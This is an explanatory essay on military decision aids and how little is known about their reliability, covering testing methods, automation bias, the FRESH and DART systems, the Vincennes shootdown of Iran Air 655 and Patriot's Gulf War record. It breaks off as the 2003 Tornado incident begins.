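# Military decision-support systems fielded without evidence of their reliability

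## What a military decision aid is, and what would show that it works

A military decision-support system, or decision aid, is software that gives a person an assessment or recommendation, which they may accept or reject. Armed forces use decision aids to identify aircraft, nominate targets and draft courses of action, which are the candidate plans a staff presents to its commander. The oldest examples predate the current interest in artificial intelligence by decades, and the newest run on language models. For most decision aids, there is little public information about how often the software is wrong when its ordinary users are working with it.

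*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divides the work of these tools into describing, predicting and recommending. Flagging suspicious vehicles in drone footage is description, forecasting where enemy troops will move is prediction, and nominating a target or ranking several plans is recommendation. A single product may do all three. Even the simplest function influences the decision somewhat, because the order in which software lists targets affects which ones the user looks at.

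### The line between advising and attacking

A military decision aid leaves the attack to someone else, unlike an autonomous weapon system, which completes the attack itself. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces the US military's definition of an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

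An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something prevents it, but the same mistake by a decision aid hurts nobody until a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun call this second risk indirect, and they conclude that reducing it depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the humans using a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law of war.

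The same machine can fall on either side of the line, depending on its mode. The US Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has picked out, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages without the operator. Which side a system falls on can also depend on policy. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, though the US company's chief executive said in 2023 that operators still make the final decision on each target. So "decision aid" describes a way of using software at least as much as a type of software, and an armed force can change how it uses a system without changing the code.

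### Three rules for identifying an aircraft

An expert system is a decision aid that applies rules based on human experts' accounts of what they do. Real systems may have many rules, but three invented ones are enough to show how such a system works. In this example, a warship's crew must identify an approaching aircraft.

1. If the aircraft returns a valid friendly code when the ship interrogates it by radio, then it is friendly.
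2. If it returns no friendly code and is flying inside a published civil air route, then it is civilian.
3. If it returns no friendly code, is flying outside every civil air route and is closing on the ship at more than 400 knots, then it is hostile.

A contact appears 15 nautical miles from the nearest air route, closing at 460 knots, and has returned no code. The program compares these facts with the conditions of each rule in turn. Rule 1 fails because there is no code, and rule 2 fails because of the contact's position. All the conditions of rule 3 hold, so the screen shows "hostile". If the operator asks why, the program can display rule 3 and the facts that satisfied it.

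Now suppose that the contact is an airliner whose pilot has left the air route to avoid a thunderstorm and is now heading towards the ship by chance. The program receives the same three facts and gives the same answer. It has applied its rules correctly, and those rules may accurately reflect what experienced officers told the developer (the company or government office that builds the system) in interviews. But nobody mentioned weather in the interviews, and the program takes in no information about it.

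The rules can also fail to identify an aircraft. One with no code, outside the air routes and closing at only 150 knots, satisfies none of the three rules, so the program offers no identification, and a busy operator may read the empty line on the display as an all-clear. An enemy pilot who has worked out rule 2 can exploit it by flying down the air route. The developer can fix each gap as it is discovered, for instance by adding a fourth rule that spares aircraft near storms, but that rule would give an attacker a reason to wait for bad weather.

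Learned systems get their behaviour from examples instead of written rules. The developer of a classifier collects thousands of labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts numerical weights until the program's outputs mostly match the labels. Given the diverted airliner, the classifier returns a score for each category, perhaps 0.9 for "hostile". The score reflects how the contact resembles the training examples, and no one can point to a rule that produced it. A language model learns to continue text, so it can write a fluent recommendation with reasons, but those reasons may not be what produced the recommendation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that classifiers and other learned systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. It also warns that language models can present false information confidently, fabricate justifications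 and make users more willing to accept a bad recommendation. A careful reader could have found the thunderstorm problem in the three rules without running them, but the same reader can learn very little from a classifier's weights, so the main way to find out where a classifier fails is to test it on many cases and count the failures.

### Why a demonstration is weak evidence

A demonstration shows the system on cases that its developer or sponsor has chosen. Suppose that the toy rules identify 70 of 100 recorded contacts correctly. The developer can show visiting generals ten of those 70, and the generals will see no errors. This can happen without dishonesty, because people rehearse before important visitors come and drop whatever went badly.

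A demonstration can mislead through who runs the system and what data it receives, as well as through the choice of cases. The person running it often helped build the system and already knows that the program doesn't account for weather. An operator, the person who uses the system in service, may have had a short course and be working at three in the morning with twenty contacts on the screen. The demonstration data are also usually better than service data, with complete tracks, a current map of the air routes and no dropouts. CSET points out that information about combat is scarce, and that sensor availability and deliberate deception skew what there is.

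A test in a conference room also lacks an enemy. When the US Department of Defense issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012, the Federation of American Scientists published its list of the ways such systems fail. The list includes degraded communications, enemy cyber attacks, jamming, spoofing, decoys and failures in human-machine interaction. Hardly any of these will occur in a conference room unless someone arranges them.

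The most basic weakness of a demonstration is that it normally yields no error rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts, because no one counts either. To measure an error rate, a tester needs a reference answer for every case, meaning the correct answer established independently of the system, and producing these is expensive. Measuring speed takes only a stopwatch, which may be part of the reason claims about military software so often concern the minutes it saves.

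Demonstrations are useful for showing that the parts connect and that the software can do the job at least once. If the system fails on cases its own developer selected, the sponsor has learned something important. A success is much less informative, because a mediocre system can succeed as well as a good one can.

### Meeting the specification and working for the user

Armed forces have long had a two-part alternative to demonstrations. The first part, developmental testing, checks whether a system meets its specification. For the toy rules, the specification might require the program to apply every rule correctly to recorded tracks and display a result within two seconds. Engineers can check this in a laboratory, and the program could score 100 per cent while calling the diverted airliner hostile, because the specification requires it to follow rules that give that result.

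An operational test checks whether a system works for its users. Ordinary users try it under realistic conditions, and people independent of the developer score the results. Here the testers would put a normal crew in front of the display, feed in traffic that includes storms, broken radios and an opposing team trying to fool the system, and compare the crew's decisions with what each aircraft really was. A system can do well in the laboratory and poorly in this test, or the reverse. For example, a program that takes three seconds instead of two fails its specification but may still serve its crew well.

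An operational test should produce evidence of reliability, meaning measured error rates, with their uncertainty, for stated tasks, conditions and users. Testers can infer little about how well a system identifies helicopters near a coast from its error rate for jets over open sea, or about how conscripts will perform with it from results with test pilots. For rare errors, they need a large number of cases to reduce the uncertainty to a tolerable level.

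US policy requires both kinds of test for weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) puts developmental and operational testing under the oversight of separate offices, and it requires confidence that a system will function "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It also calls for data collection after fielding. But the directive applies only to weapon systems, so the most explicit requirement for realistic trials may not cover a program that only produces a list of suggested targets. Other acquisition rules may still require tests of such software.

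People disagree about whether it should reach that far. Just Security finds it unclear where AI that proposes courses of action would fall under the Pentagon's categories. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that software which selects targets and directs weapons without further human intervention should itself count as an autonomous weapon. That would close part of the gap, but the definition would still exclude software that recommends a target and then waits for a person, however heavily the person relies on it.

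KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the US Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress. The auditors questioned 10 officials, each involved in building a different military AI project. The projects included tools for identifying targets and improving tactical decisions. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, as a competent team should. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, which is more worrying because errors that appear only in service will go uncounted if nobody is watching for them. The sample was small, at 10 projects out of more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

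### Four things that can happen to a piece of advice

An operational test of a decision aid has to score the operator as well as the program. The advice can be right or wrong, and the operator can follow or reject it, which gives four outcomes. The table below illustrates them with percentages of all trials from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which the AI's advice was correct on 75 per cent of trials. These percentages should not be assumed to hold in a command post.

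| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Right advice followed: 54.2% | Right advice rejected: 20.8% (where algorithm aversion does its damage) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Wrong advice followed: 15.3% (where automation bias does its damage) | Wrong advice rejected: 9.7% |

Automation bias means following a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. It includes failing to act because the machine gave no alert, so the crew that ignores the slow aircraft because the display is blank belongs in the lower left cell. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, rejecting a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Both terms describe a pattern over many decisions. An operator who follows an aid that is right 99 times in 100 will occasionally follow it when it is wrong, and one such error does not prove bias.

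The experiment also shows why the accuracy of the software does not determine the accuracy of the decisions made with it. Participants followed right advice on 54.2 per cent of trials and rejected wrong advice on 9.7 per cent, so they responded appropriately on 63.9 per cent. Had they accepted all the advice, the figure would have been 75 per cent. They rejected a larger share of the wrong advice than of the right advice, but there was three times as much right advice to reject. In a task with only two possible answers, where rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one, their decisions would have been less accurate than the software alone.

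Teams using equally accurate software can perform differently. In one condition of the experiment, participants followed 67.8 per cent of the correct advice and overrode 43.8 per cent of the incorrect advice. In another, they followed 77.4 per cent and overrode 35.4 per cent. The AI was right on three trials in four, so participants responded appropriately on about 62 per cent of trials in the first condition and 67 per cent in the second. The second group did better by agreeing more often, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports no improvement in telling good advice from bad. If the software became less accurate in a new theatre of war, agreeing more often could make the team's decisions worse.

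An operator's use of advice can be judged by two standards. The first is calibrated reliance, which means trusting advice as much as its measured accuracy justifies. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a more demanding standard, under which people must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Under this standard, someone who accepts everything from an accurate system is merely complying. Complying with a good aid may be the best policy available to an operator who has no information beyond the screen, but that operator is not checking anything, so an assurance that a human reviews each recommendation adds little safety. The more demanding standard seems right wherever armed forces count on the human to catch the machine's errors. Calibrated reliance requires a measured accuracy, which an operator who has seen only a demonstration does not have.

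A person can agree with a system's advice without being influenced by it. An officer who had already judged an aircraft hostile before the display showed "hostile" has not followed the advice. To separate agreement from influence, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) records each person's answer before and after the advice, and defines over-reliance as abandoning a correct first answer for wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts acceptance only where the person and the machine first disagreed. Where there is no first answer, it uses a comparison group that worked without AI. If 40 per cent of that group disagree with the machine on a case, but only 20 per cent of those who saw its advice do, the advice persuaded half of those who would otherwise have disagreed.

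A single accuracy figure can also mislead because the things an aid must tell apart are seldom equally common. If 99 of every 100 aircraft near the ship are civilian, a program that always displays "civilian" is 99 per cent accurate but misses every attacker. Testers therefore need the table to show results for hostile and civilian aircraft separately, because missing an attacker can kill the ship's crew, while mistaking a civilian aircraft for an attacker can kill the people aboard it.

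Two of the four cells are especially hard to fill in service. When a crew follows advice and fires, there is wreckage to examine and perhaps an inquiry, but when it rejects advice and holds fire, the aircraft flies on and often nobody establishes what it was. CSET recommends that units document both the flaws of their systems and the mistakes of their users, much as the services already report mishaps. Without such records and a way to find out afterwards what the rejected targets were, a force may not know how often its decision aid was right, even after years of use.

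## Expert systems for commanders in the 1980s and the DART planner of 1991

In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, published a plan to build artificial intelligence for the armed forces. The resulting Strategic Computing Initiative ran until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. DARPA (1983) began by arguing that existing computers, with their "inflexible program logic", adapted poorly when an enemy did something unexpected, and it promised a new generation of machine intelligence as the remedy.

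Computers and People (1985), a magazine that reprinted a critique of DARPA's plan, lists the applications promised to each service. The Army would get vehicles that could navigate and plan their actions on their own, and the Air Force would get a "pilot's associate" for aircrew who were receiving more data than they could handle. The Navy would get a battle management system that forecast likely events, generated and evaluated courses of action, and explained its reasoning. Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, write that DARPA's managers included these applications to satisfy generals and to justify the programme to Congress.

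By the late 1980s the programme was clearly not going to reach the machine intelligence it had aimed for, and the DARPA office in charge cut its AI funding deeply. By then the Navy already had an expert system running at Pacific Fleet headquarters in Pearl Harbor.

### FRESH at Pacific Fleet headquarters

The Force Requirements Expert System, or FRESH, helped the Pacific Fleet's staff schedule ships and find a substitute when one broke down. Work on it began in 1985 and cost about $10 million. The contractors, Texas Instruments and BTG, drew its rules from the fleet's officers and installed an early version at the headquarters, then sent new software every 45 to 90 days. *System Input/Output Changes Required to Export the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH)* (Sherwood, 1988) describes how the staff used it. Sherwood, a Navy supply officer, visited the headquarters for this master's thesis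 on what the Atlantic Fleet would need to change before adopting the system.

In one of the Navy's practice scenarios for FRESH, the cruiser Worden is about to leave Pearl Harbor for the Sea of Japan on a mission that requires a particular air-search radar, and it reports that the radar has failed. The program compares the ship's reported readiness with a threshold the staff have set, and issues an alert. An officer can then ask which other cruisers in port have that radar, whether it works, how much fuel they carry and what they are due to do next. FRESH could also rank possible replacements by how well they could do the mission, estimate the fuel each would burn on the way, and explain the ranking. It took account of the Navy's six-month limit on deployments.

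Sherwood thought the system was best at letting officers test schedule changes without altering the real data. The Atlantic Fleet's staff, who did such work by hand, told him that they rarely attempted it. He was less impressed by the rest of the system. The daily alert list showed that a ship was unready but not why, so someone had to look up whether the cause was, for example, a major equipment failure or a gap in training. The five-year schedules assumed that escorts would follow their aircraft carrier's maintenance timetable, although a destroyer has maintenance needs of its own. According to the documentation, these long-range schedules would feed into the quarterly ones, but officers still wrote the quarterly schedules by hand and entered them into the program. Sherwood called the prototype's real-time operational uses "very limited".

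The thesis contains one result that resembles a measurement. Sherwood watched the staff use FRESH to update casualty reports and decide what to do about them, and found that work that had taken several hours now took minutes. He cites this to support a broader claim that preliminary results showed the program matching the staff "both in timeliness and quality of product". The observation supports only the claim about timeliness. Showing quality would have required comparing the program's recommendations with reference answers, and Sherwood gives no such comparison. He says that he did not set out to prove the system's effectiveness.

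FRESH's database held duplicate and incorrect entries, and errors were widespread in its records of each ship's equipment. The Navy had supplied the equipment list of the first ship in each class, and the database applied that list to the rest, so it listed every Spruance-class destroyer with the Spruance's radars and weapons. The office that kept the Navy's master equipment file thought that, five years after construction of a class began, later ships shared at most half of the first ship's equipment. The program's most useful function, ranking replacements for a disabled ship, relied on these records. An officer looking for a replacement destroyer might therefore get a well-explained ranking that included a ship without the necessary radar.

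The contractors told Sherwood that they could hardly test a module of the program fully, if at all, because users could ask it an almost unlimited number of questions. When they found a fault, they had trouble telling whether it was in the program or the database, which almost doubled the time needed to fix it. They couldn't test every question, but they could have measured an error rate by drawing a few hundred questions from the staff's daily work, having officers establish the answers from the ships themselves, and counting the mistakes. The Navy wrote 22 short exercises for FRESH, but they were meant to test whether users could operate its menus.

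The Pacific Fleet's goals for the prototype may help explain the gap. The eight goals included faster decisions, more consistent logic with less emotion, and better exploration of "what if" questions, but none set a tolerable rate of wrong answers. Sherwood also noted that the staff might become interested in a wider range of alerts once FRESH had proved that it could identify significant events correctly, which implies that it had not yet done so to their satisfaction. He nevertheless recommended that the Navy extend it to the Atlantic Fleet, whose schedulers were eager for anything that would reduce their workload. After FRESH had been in service for two years, its promoters were claiming demonstrated gains in accuracy as well as speed. Sherwood saw the gain in speed himself, but his account offers no comparable support for the gain in accuracy.

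### Why a correct program can still be wrong

Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman had objected to the whole programme before FRESH existed. They were leaders of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which grew out of discussions about nuclear war among researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory. Ornstein had worked on SAGE, an early computerised air-defence system. In a 1984 article that Finn and DuPont quote, the three wrote that AI systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". They argued against using such systems for decisions with potentially devastating consequences.

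*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) explains why better programming would not remove the problem. On 5 October 1960 the American missile-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large Soviet attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. Nobody launched a counter-attack. The people who met to assess the warning doubted it, partly because the system was new and partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

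Smith argued that proving the warning program correct would not necessarily have prevented the error. Before writing a program, designers choose which features of the world to represent, and this simplified picture is the model. A traffic-light controller, for example, may detect vehicles by their metal and can therefore miss a bicycle. A proof of correctness shows that the program meets a specification written in terms of the model. It cannot show that the model matches the world, and Smith held that no theory of that relation existed. If the model at Thule included missiles but not the moon, a program could have met its specification and still raised the alarm.

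FRESH's equipment records are a peacetime example of the same failure. Its model treated all ships of a class as identical, so even flawless reasoning would produce wrong answers about particular ships. War makes such mismatches more likely, because an opponent looks for situations that the designers left out. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, later went further, writing in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

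Smith recognised that adding a person does not settle whether a system is reliable. Designers who leave people out can predict the system's behaviour with more confidence, but they lose the common sense that prevailed in 1960. If they include people, they must account for operators who do the wrong thing, as happened in the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. They can avoid this difficulty by specifying only how the machine responds to each operator action, but then a proof covers only the machine, not whether the machine and operator work together. A decision aid has the same defect if its specification leaves out what its user does with the output.

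Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reports that Terry Winograd, a computer scientist and another member of the group, worried that expert systems isolate experts from the unforeseen consequences of their decisions. An officer who has explained his reasoning to a programmer may not be present when the program applies it to a case he never imagined.

The programme's defenders could answer that older computers failed in unexpected situations because their logic was rigid, as DARPA maintained, and that the sensible response was to fund research into machines that could adapt. Smith's argument partly supports this. A robot arm that reaches for a wheel and misses can use its sensors to correct its model and try again, and a military system might do the same. But Smith adds that learning in this way requires that mistakes be minor enough to recover from. Mistakes in a fleet schedule usually are,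 but a mistaken decision to launch missiles is not.

A better reply is that people also work from partial models, as Smith grants, so a partial model alone cannot disqualify a decision-maker. The people who assessed the 1960 warning could consider Khrushchev's visit, which the warning system could not, but an officer may not always have such a fact to hand. Only a trial can settle whether officers, a program or the two together make the fewest errors at a given task. The critics showed that a proof of correctness cannot replace that trial, but not how often any system would fail.

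Many computer scientists supported the programme, including some of the critics' colleagues at Xerox. According to Finn and DuPont, supporters saw a chance to change computing research for generations. The critics could have accepted that as a reason to fund the research and still objected to commanders relying on the results.

### DART and the movement plans for the Gulf War

The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART, came out of the same programme and was used to plan transport. An army going overseas needs a plan for what must travel, from where, by which ship or aircraft and by what date. In November 1989 an exercise called Proud Eagle exposed bottlenecks in the military's support systems. When developers proposed DART a year later, the military immediately asked for a prototype. BBN and ISX, two companies working with the Air Force's Rome Laboratory, had one ready in eight weeks.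 US Transportation Command received it in 1991, at the start of Desert Storm, the campaign against Iraqi forces in Kuwait. At the time, planners had to move equipment from bases in Europe to Saudi Arabia.

In a 1994 conference paper, Stephen Cross and Richard Estrada called the method "accelerated evolutionary development". Developers hand over a rough version early, users find out what is wrong with it, and the developers revise it. FRESH had been developed in much the same way. The method is good for finding out whether planners can use a tool and whether it does the job they need done, but it doesn't produce an error rate unless somebody records the errors.

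DART combined databases of what had to move with programs that scheduled the transport and tested whether a plan was feasible. Suppose a plan requires 40,000 tonnes of equipment to reach a Saudi port by day 30. The assigned ships can carry a total of 25,000 tonnes and need 20 days for the voyage each way. They can make one delivery by day 30, and the next would arrive on day 60, so the plan falls 15,000 tonnes short. The software can report the shortfall, and the planner can then add ships, change the date or send some of the cargo by air, and retest the plan.

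A planner can check that result by hand. Finding a good schedule for thousands of loads is hard because there are so many combinations to try, but checking one means confirming a long list of simple facts: no ship is overloaded, none is in two places at once, and every load arrives before its deadline. Days may pass between the plan and the sailing, so there is time to check, and port staff and ships' crews may notice mistakes in their own parts of the schedule. A wrong entry could still delay a unit that badly needed its equipment, but in most cases somebody could correct it before the ship left. The crew in the earlier example of the diverted airliner had no such list to work through and perhaps a minute or two to decide.

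This kind of check would miss some errors. The sums could be right even if the port had lost half its cranes and the data did not show it, a weakness FRESH also had with its equipment records. A planner also cannot easily tell whether a much better schedule exists. Later software that drafted battle plans was much harder to check this way than DART, because arithmetic cannot confirm what an enemy will do.

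DART's reputation rests largely on the claim that by 1995 it had repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI research over the previous 30 years. The usual references for this claim are a May 2002 article by Sara Reese Hedberg in *IEEE Intelligent Systems* and a 2004 article by Antonio Lopez, Jerome Comello and William Cleckner in *Military Review*, both published at least seven years after 1995.

To support the claim that DART repaid three decades of DARPA's AI research, one would need to know what the same transport would have cost without DART, how much of the difference was due to the software rather than the planners, and which DARPA projects counted as AI. The cost without DART can only be estimated, because that transport never happened. Accounts of DART's savings in the Gulf War range from millions of dollars to billions. Strategic Computing alone cost about $1 billion, although part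 of that went on hardware, so savings in the millions could hardly have repaid the research.

Even a careful audit that confirmed the claimed savings would be evidence of DART's value but not of its reliability. DART could have saved a lot of money while making frequent mistakes in its plans, provided that planners caught them, and planners could not infer from the savings how many mistakes to expect in the next plan.

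## Aegis and Patriot: crews who overruled the machine and crews who followed it

The crew of an air-defence system may have only minutes to check its output, whereas a transport planner could check a DART schedule for days before a ship sailed. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, about seven minutes after the ship's radar first detected it. Some 290 people were killed. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

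The crew that fired at the Tornado accepted a wrong classification from its system. Some researchers say the Vincennes crew rejected a correct one, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines a long-range radar with computers, displays and missile controls. Aegis recorded the airliner's position, height and speed throughout the flight, and the buttons that most of the operators pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military's investigation, had these recordings, but his team could not recover what the captain and his air-warfare adviser had selected on their own displays. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the recordings with the crew's testimony.

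The captain, Will Rogers, was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. Three minutes later one of the ship's guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other gun, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the control room. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Iran had also moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civil aircraft shared.

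An operator first labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for anything taking off from Iran. The crew then checked its replies to the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio signal and receives a code in return. Aegis recorded only one code from the airliner, 6760 in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use. But the identification supervisor saw code 1100 in Mode II on a separate indicator, and intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s.

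The indicator probably misled him because it did not follow the airliner. He had selected the aircraft as it left the runway, and its symbol then moved across his screen towards the ship, but for almost 90 seconds the indicator stayed set to receive signals from the area around Bandar Abbas. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the Mode II reply, and atmospheric conditions that day could have carried the signal to the ship. The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice network, and another crew member labelled the aircraft's symbol "F-14" on the large screen.

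The supervisor had checked the airline timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes later than any scheduled departure. One officer jumped up and told Captain Rogers that the plane might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, and nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label.

The crew's second mistake was about the airliner's altitude. The airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it. But in the flight's last minute or so, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed information about aircraft to the rest of the team, reported over the voice network that it was descending.

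| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported or later recalled by at least one crew member |
|---|---|---|
| **IFF reply** | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| **Altitude at 15 nautical miles** | About 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| **Flight at about the time of firing** | 12,000 feet, 380 knots, climbing | 7,800 feet, 445 knots, descending |

Some of the crew had read the altitude correctly. The ship's radio warnings to the aircraft gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, then 10,000. But the large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched could not show altitude. It appeared only as a number on individual consoles, so an operator had to remember the previous number to know whether the aircraft was climbing. Rogers was watching the gunboats and relied on his air-warfare adviser, who had the number on his console. The adviser passed on the reports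 of a descent without checking it, and later said he had no reason to doubt the people who made them.

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the false reports. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which the coordinator, once convinced that he was watching an F-14 attack, unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty also raised the simpler possibility that the coordinator had read out the aircraft's falling range and that he or his listeners had mistaken it for altitude.

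The recordings contain another possible source of error. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner's track 4474, and the data link between ships then changed it to 4131. A British warship soon used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. That aircraft was moving at 448 knots, close to the false speed in the table, and one operator on the Vincennes selected its track for five seconds. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up over number 4131 on the data link, but somebody could still have looked up the old number and read the other aircraft's speed.

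Rogers had permission to fire when the aircraft came within 20 miles, but he waited because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it. He turned the firing key when it was about 11 miles away. In the two minutes before that, one operator had pressed the button more than 20 times to request radar guidance for the missiles, without effect, because the anti-air warfare coordinator had not completed the authorisation. The coordinator kept pressing "engage" when the system was prompting him to select a weapon. He was new to the position and had qualified only through on-the-job training.

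Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered any warning and was low enough to attack. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

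The frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Two of its crew recalled identifying the aircraft as a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca, and the ship's captain judged it no threat. This suggests that the available data allowed a better decision, although the Sides was in an easier position because the aircraft was not heading for it and its captain was not in a gun battle. The captain had also not necessarily concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, since his reasons included the F-14's limited ability to attack ships.

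### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of how US Army cadets use advice, states that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. It gives the case as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do.

Fogarty's findings do not support this. Crowe wrote in his endorsement of the findings that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft" it tracked, and that people still had to make that judgement. The crew supplied the identity on the display, first "unknown, assumed enemy" and then "F-14", which Crist said they had entered into the system as an authoritative identification.

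Aegis could apply some identification rules automatically, much like the three-rule program for identifying aircraft. One rule in force that day labeled an unidentified track an assumed enemy if it was flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 knots or more. The airliner never flew above 14,000 feet or faster than 400 knots, so it did not meet the rule's conditions, but that did not identify it as civilian either.

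Aegis got the flight data right. An alert officer could have inferred from the steady climb, the Mode III code and the position inside an air corridor that the aircraft was probably an airliner, though none of these facts was conclusive. Any aircraft can send a Mode III code, and Crowe pointed out that an attacker might fly in a corridor to confuse its target.

The crew therefore had no correct recommendation to reject, so algorithm aversion describes their actions poorly. Their first mistake was closer to automation bias, because the supervisor trusted a code on his indicator without realising that it might belong to another aircraft. They overruled the machine only in that they believed a spoken report of a descent while accurate altitudes were on their consoles. As far as the testimony shows, Rogers himself never compared the report with those altitudes.

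Fogarty called the system's performance excellent and said it had functioned as designed, but he recommended adding an indicator that would follow the selected aircraft and an option to show altitude on the large screen. Crowe wanted further work on the displays, and the US Navy later studied the problem in trials of decision aids.

The false account also spread beyond the ship. The Vincennes reported to its superiors that the aircraft had been descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe at first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal corridor. Without the tapes, investigators would have had to weigh the matching but mistaken testimony of several operators.

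### Counting Patriot's successes in 1991

The Army had no comparable record of how Patriot performed in the 1991 Gulf War, when its batteries fired at Scud ballistic missiles that Iraq launched at Saudi Arabia and Israel. In December 1991 the Army claimed success against more than 80 per cent of the Scuds Patriot engaged in Saudi Arabia and more than 50 per cent of those in Israel. Patriot's project manager put the overall figure at 70 per cent. In April 1992 Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), told a subcommittee that the evidence did not support that figure. GAO added that the quality of the performance data was under review. The Army later lowered its claims.

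In September 1992, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* reported that about 9 per cent of Patriot launches had produced strong evidence that the target was destroyed, such as a disabled Scud with Patriot fragments embedded in it. Another 16 per cent of engagements had weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close to a Scud.

Patriot may have hit more than 9 per cent of its targets. For roughly three-quarters of the engagements there was no evidence of either kind, and many of those could have been hits or misses. The auditors mainly concluded that nobody could determine the success rate precisely, because the Army had not collected the data during the war.

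Scoring the engagements was difficult even where there was wreckage. Some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged broke up in flight and landed with dud or partly burned warheads, so a dud found after an engagement might have failed without the Patriot. The Army's evaluators included officials from the Patriot programme office, who had a stake in the result. An independent team would still have lacked the missing recordings, but it might have been slower to count doubtful cases as successes.

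Theodore Postol of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the system's best-known critic, also had trouble with his evidence. He argued that Patriot had destroyed no Scud warheads at all, relying heavily on 140 videos made by television crews. Experts consulted by GAO (1992) thought such footage was an unreliable way to count hits and misses, partly because it lacked depth and had poor picture quality. The argument was still going on when *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed the Army's two studies alongside the work of its critics.

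GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) describes how a software fault caused a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, to fail to track and intercept an incoming Scud in 1991. The fault introduced a tracking error that grew for as long as the computer kept running. The battery had been operating continuously for over 100 hours, and by then the system was searching the wrong part of the sky. Two weeks earlier, Army officials had received Israeli data indicating that the system became less accurate the longer it ran.

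A test team that restarted the computer every morning might have found almost no errors and reported an excellent hit rate. That rate would have badly misled a crew that left the computer on for four days, because it was accurate only for a freshly started machine.

The dispute over 1991 was about how many enemy missiles Patriot had destroyed. Even if Patriot had destroyed every Scud it engaged, the Army could not have learned from that how often the system would mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. In 2003, its crews would be operating with many friendly aircraft overhead.

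### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Shortly before three in the morning, local time, on 23 March 2003, the second of a pair of Royal Air Force Tornados was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. It was just under 18,000 feet and had begun to descend. A nearby Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. The missile appeared to be coming straight at the battery, and the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

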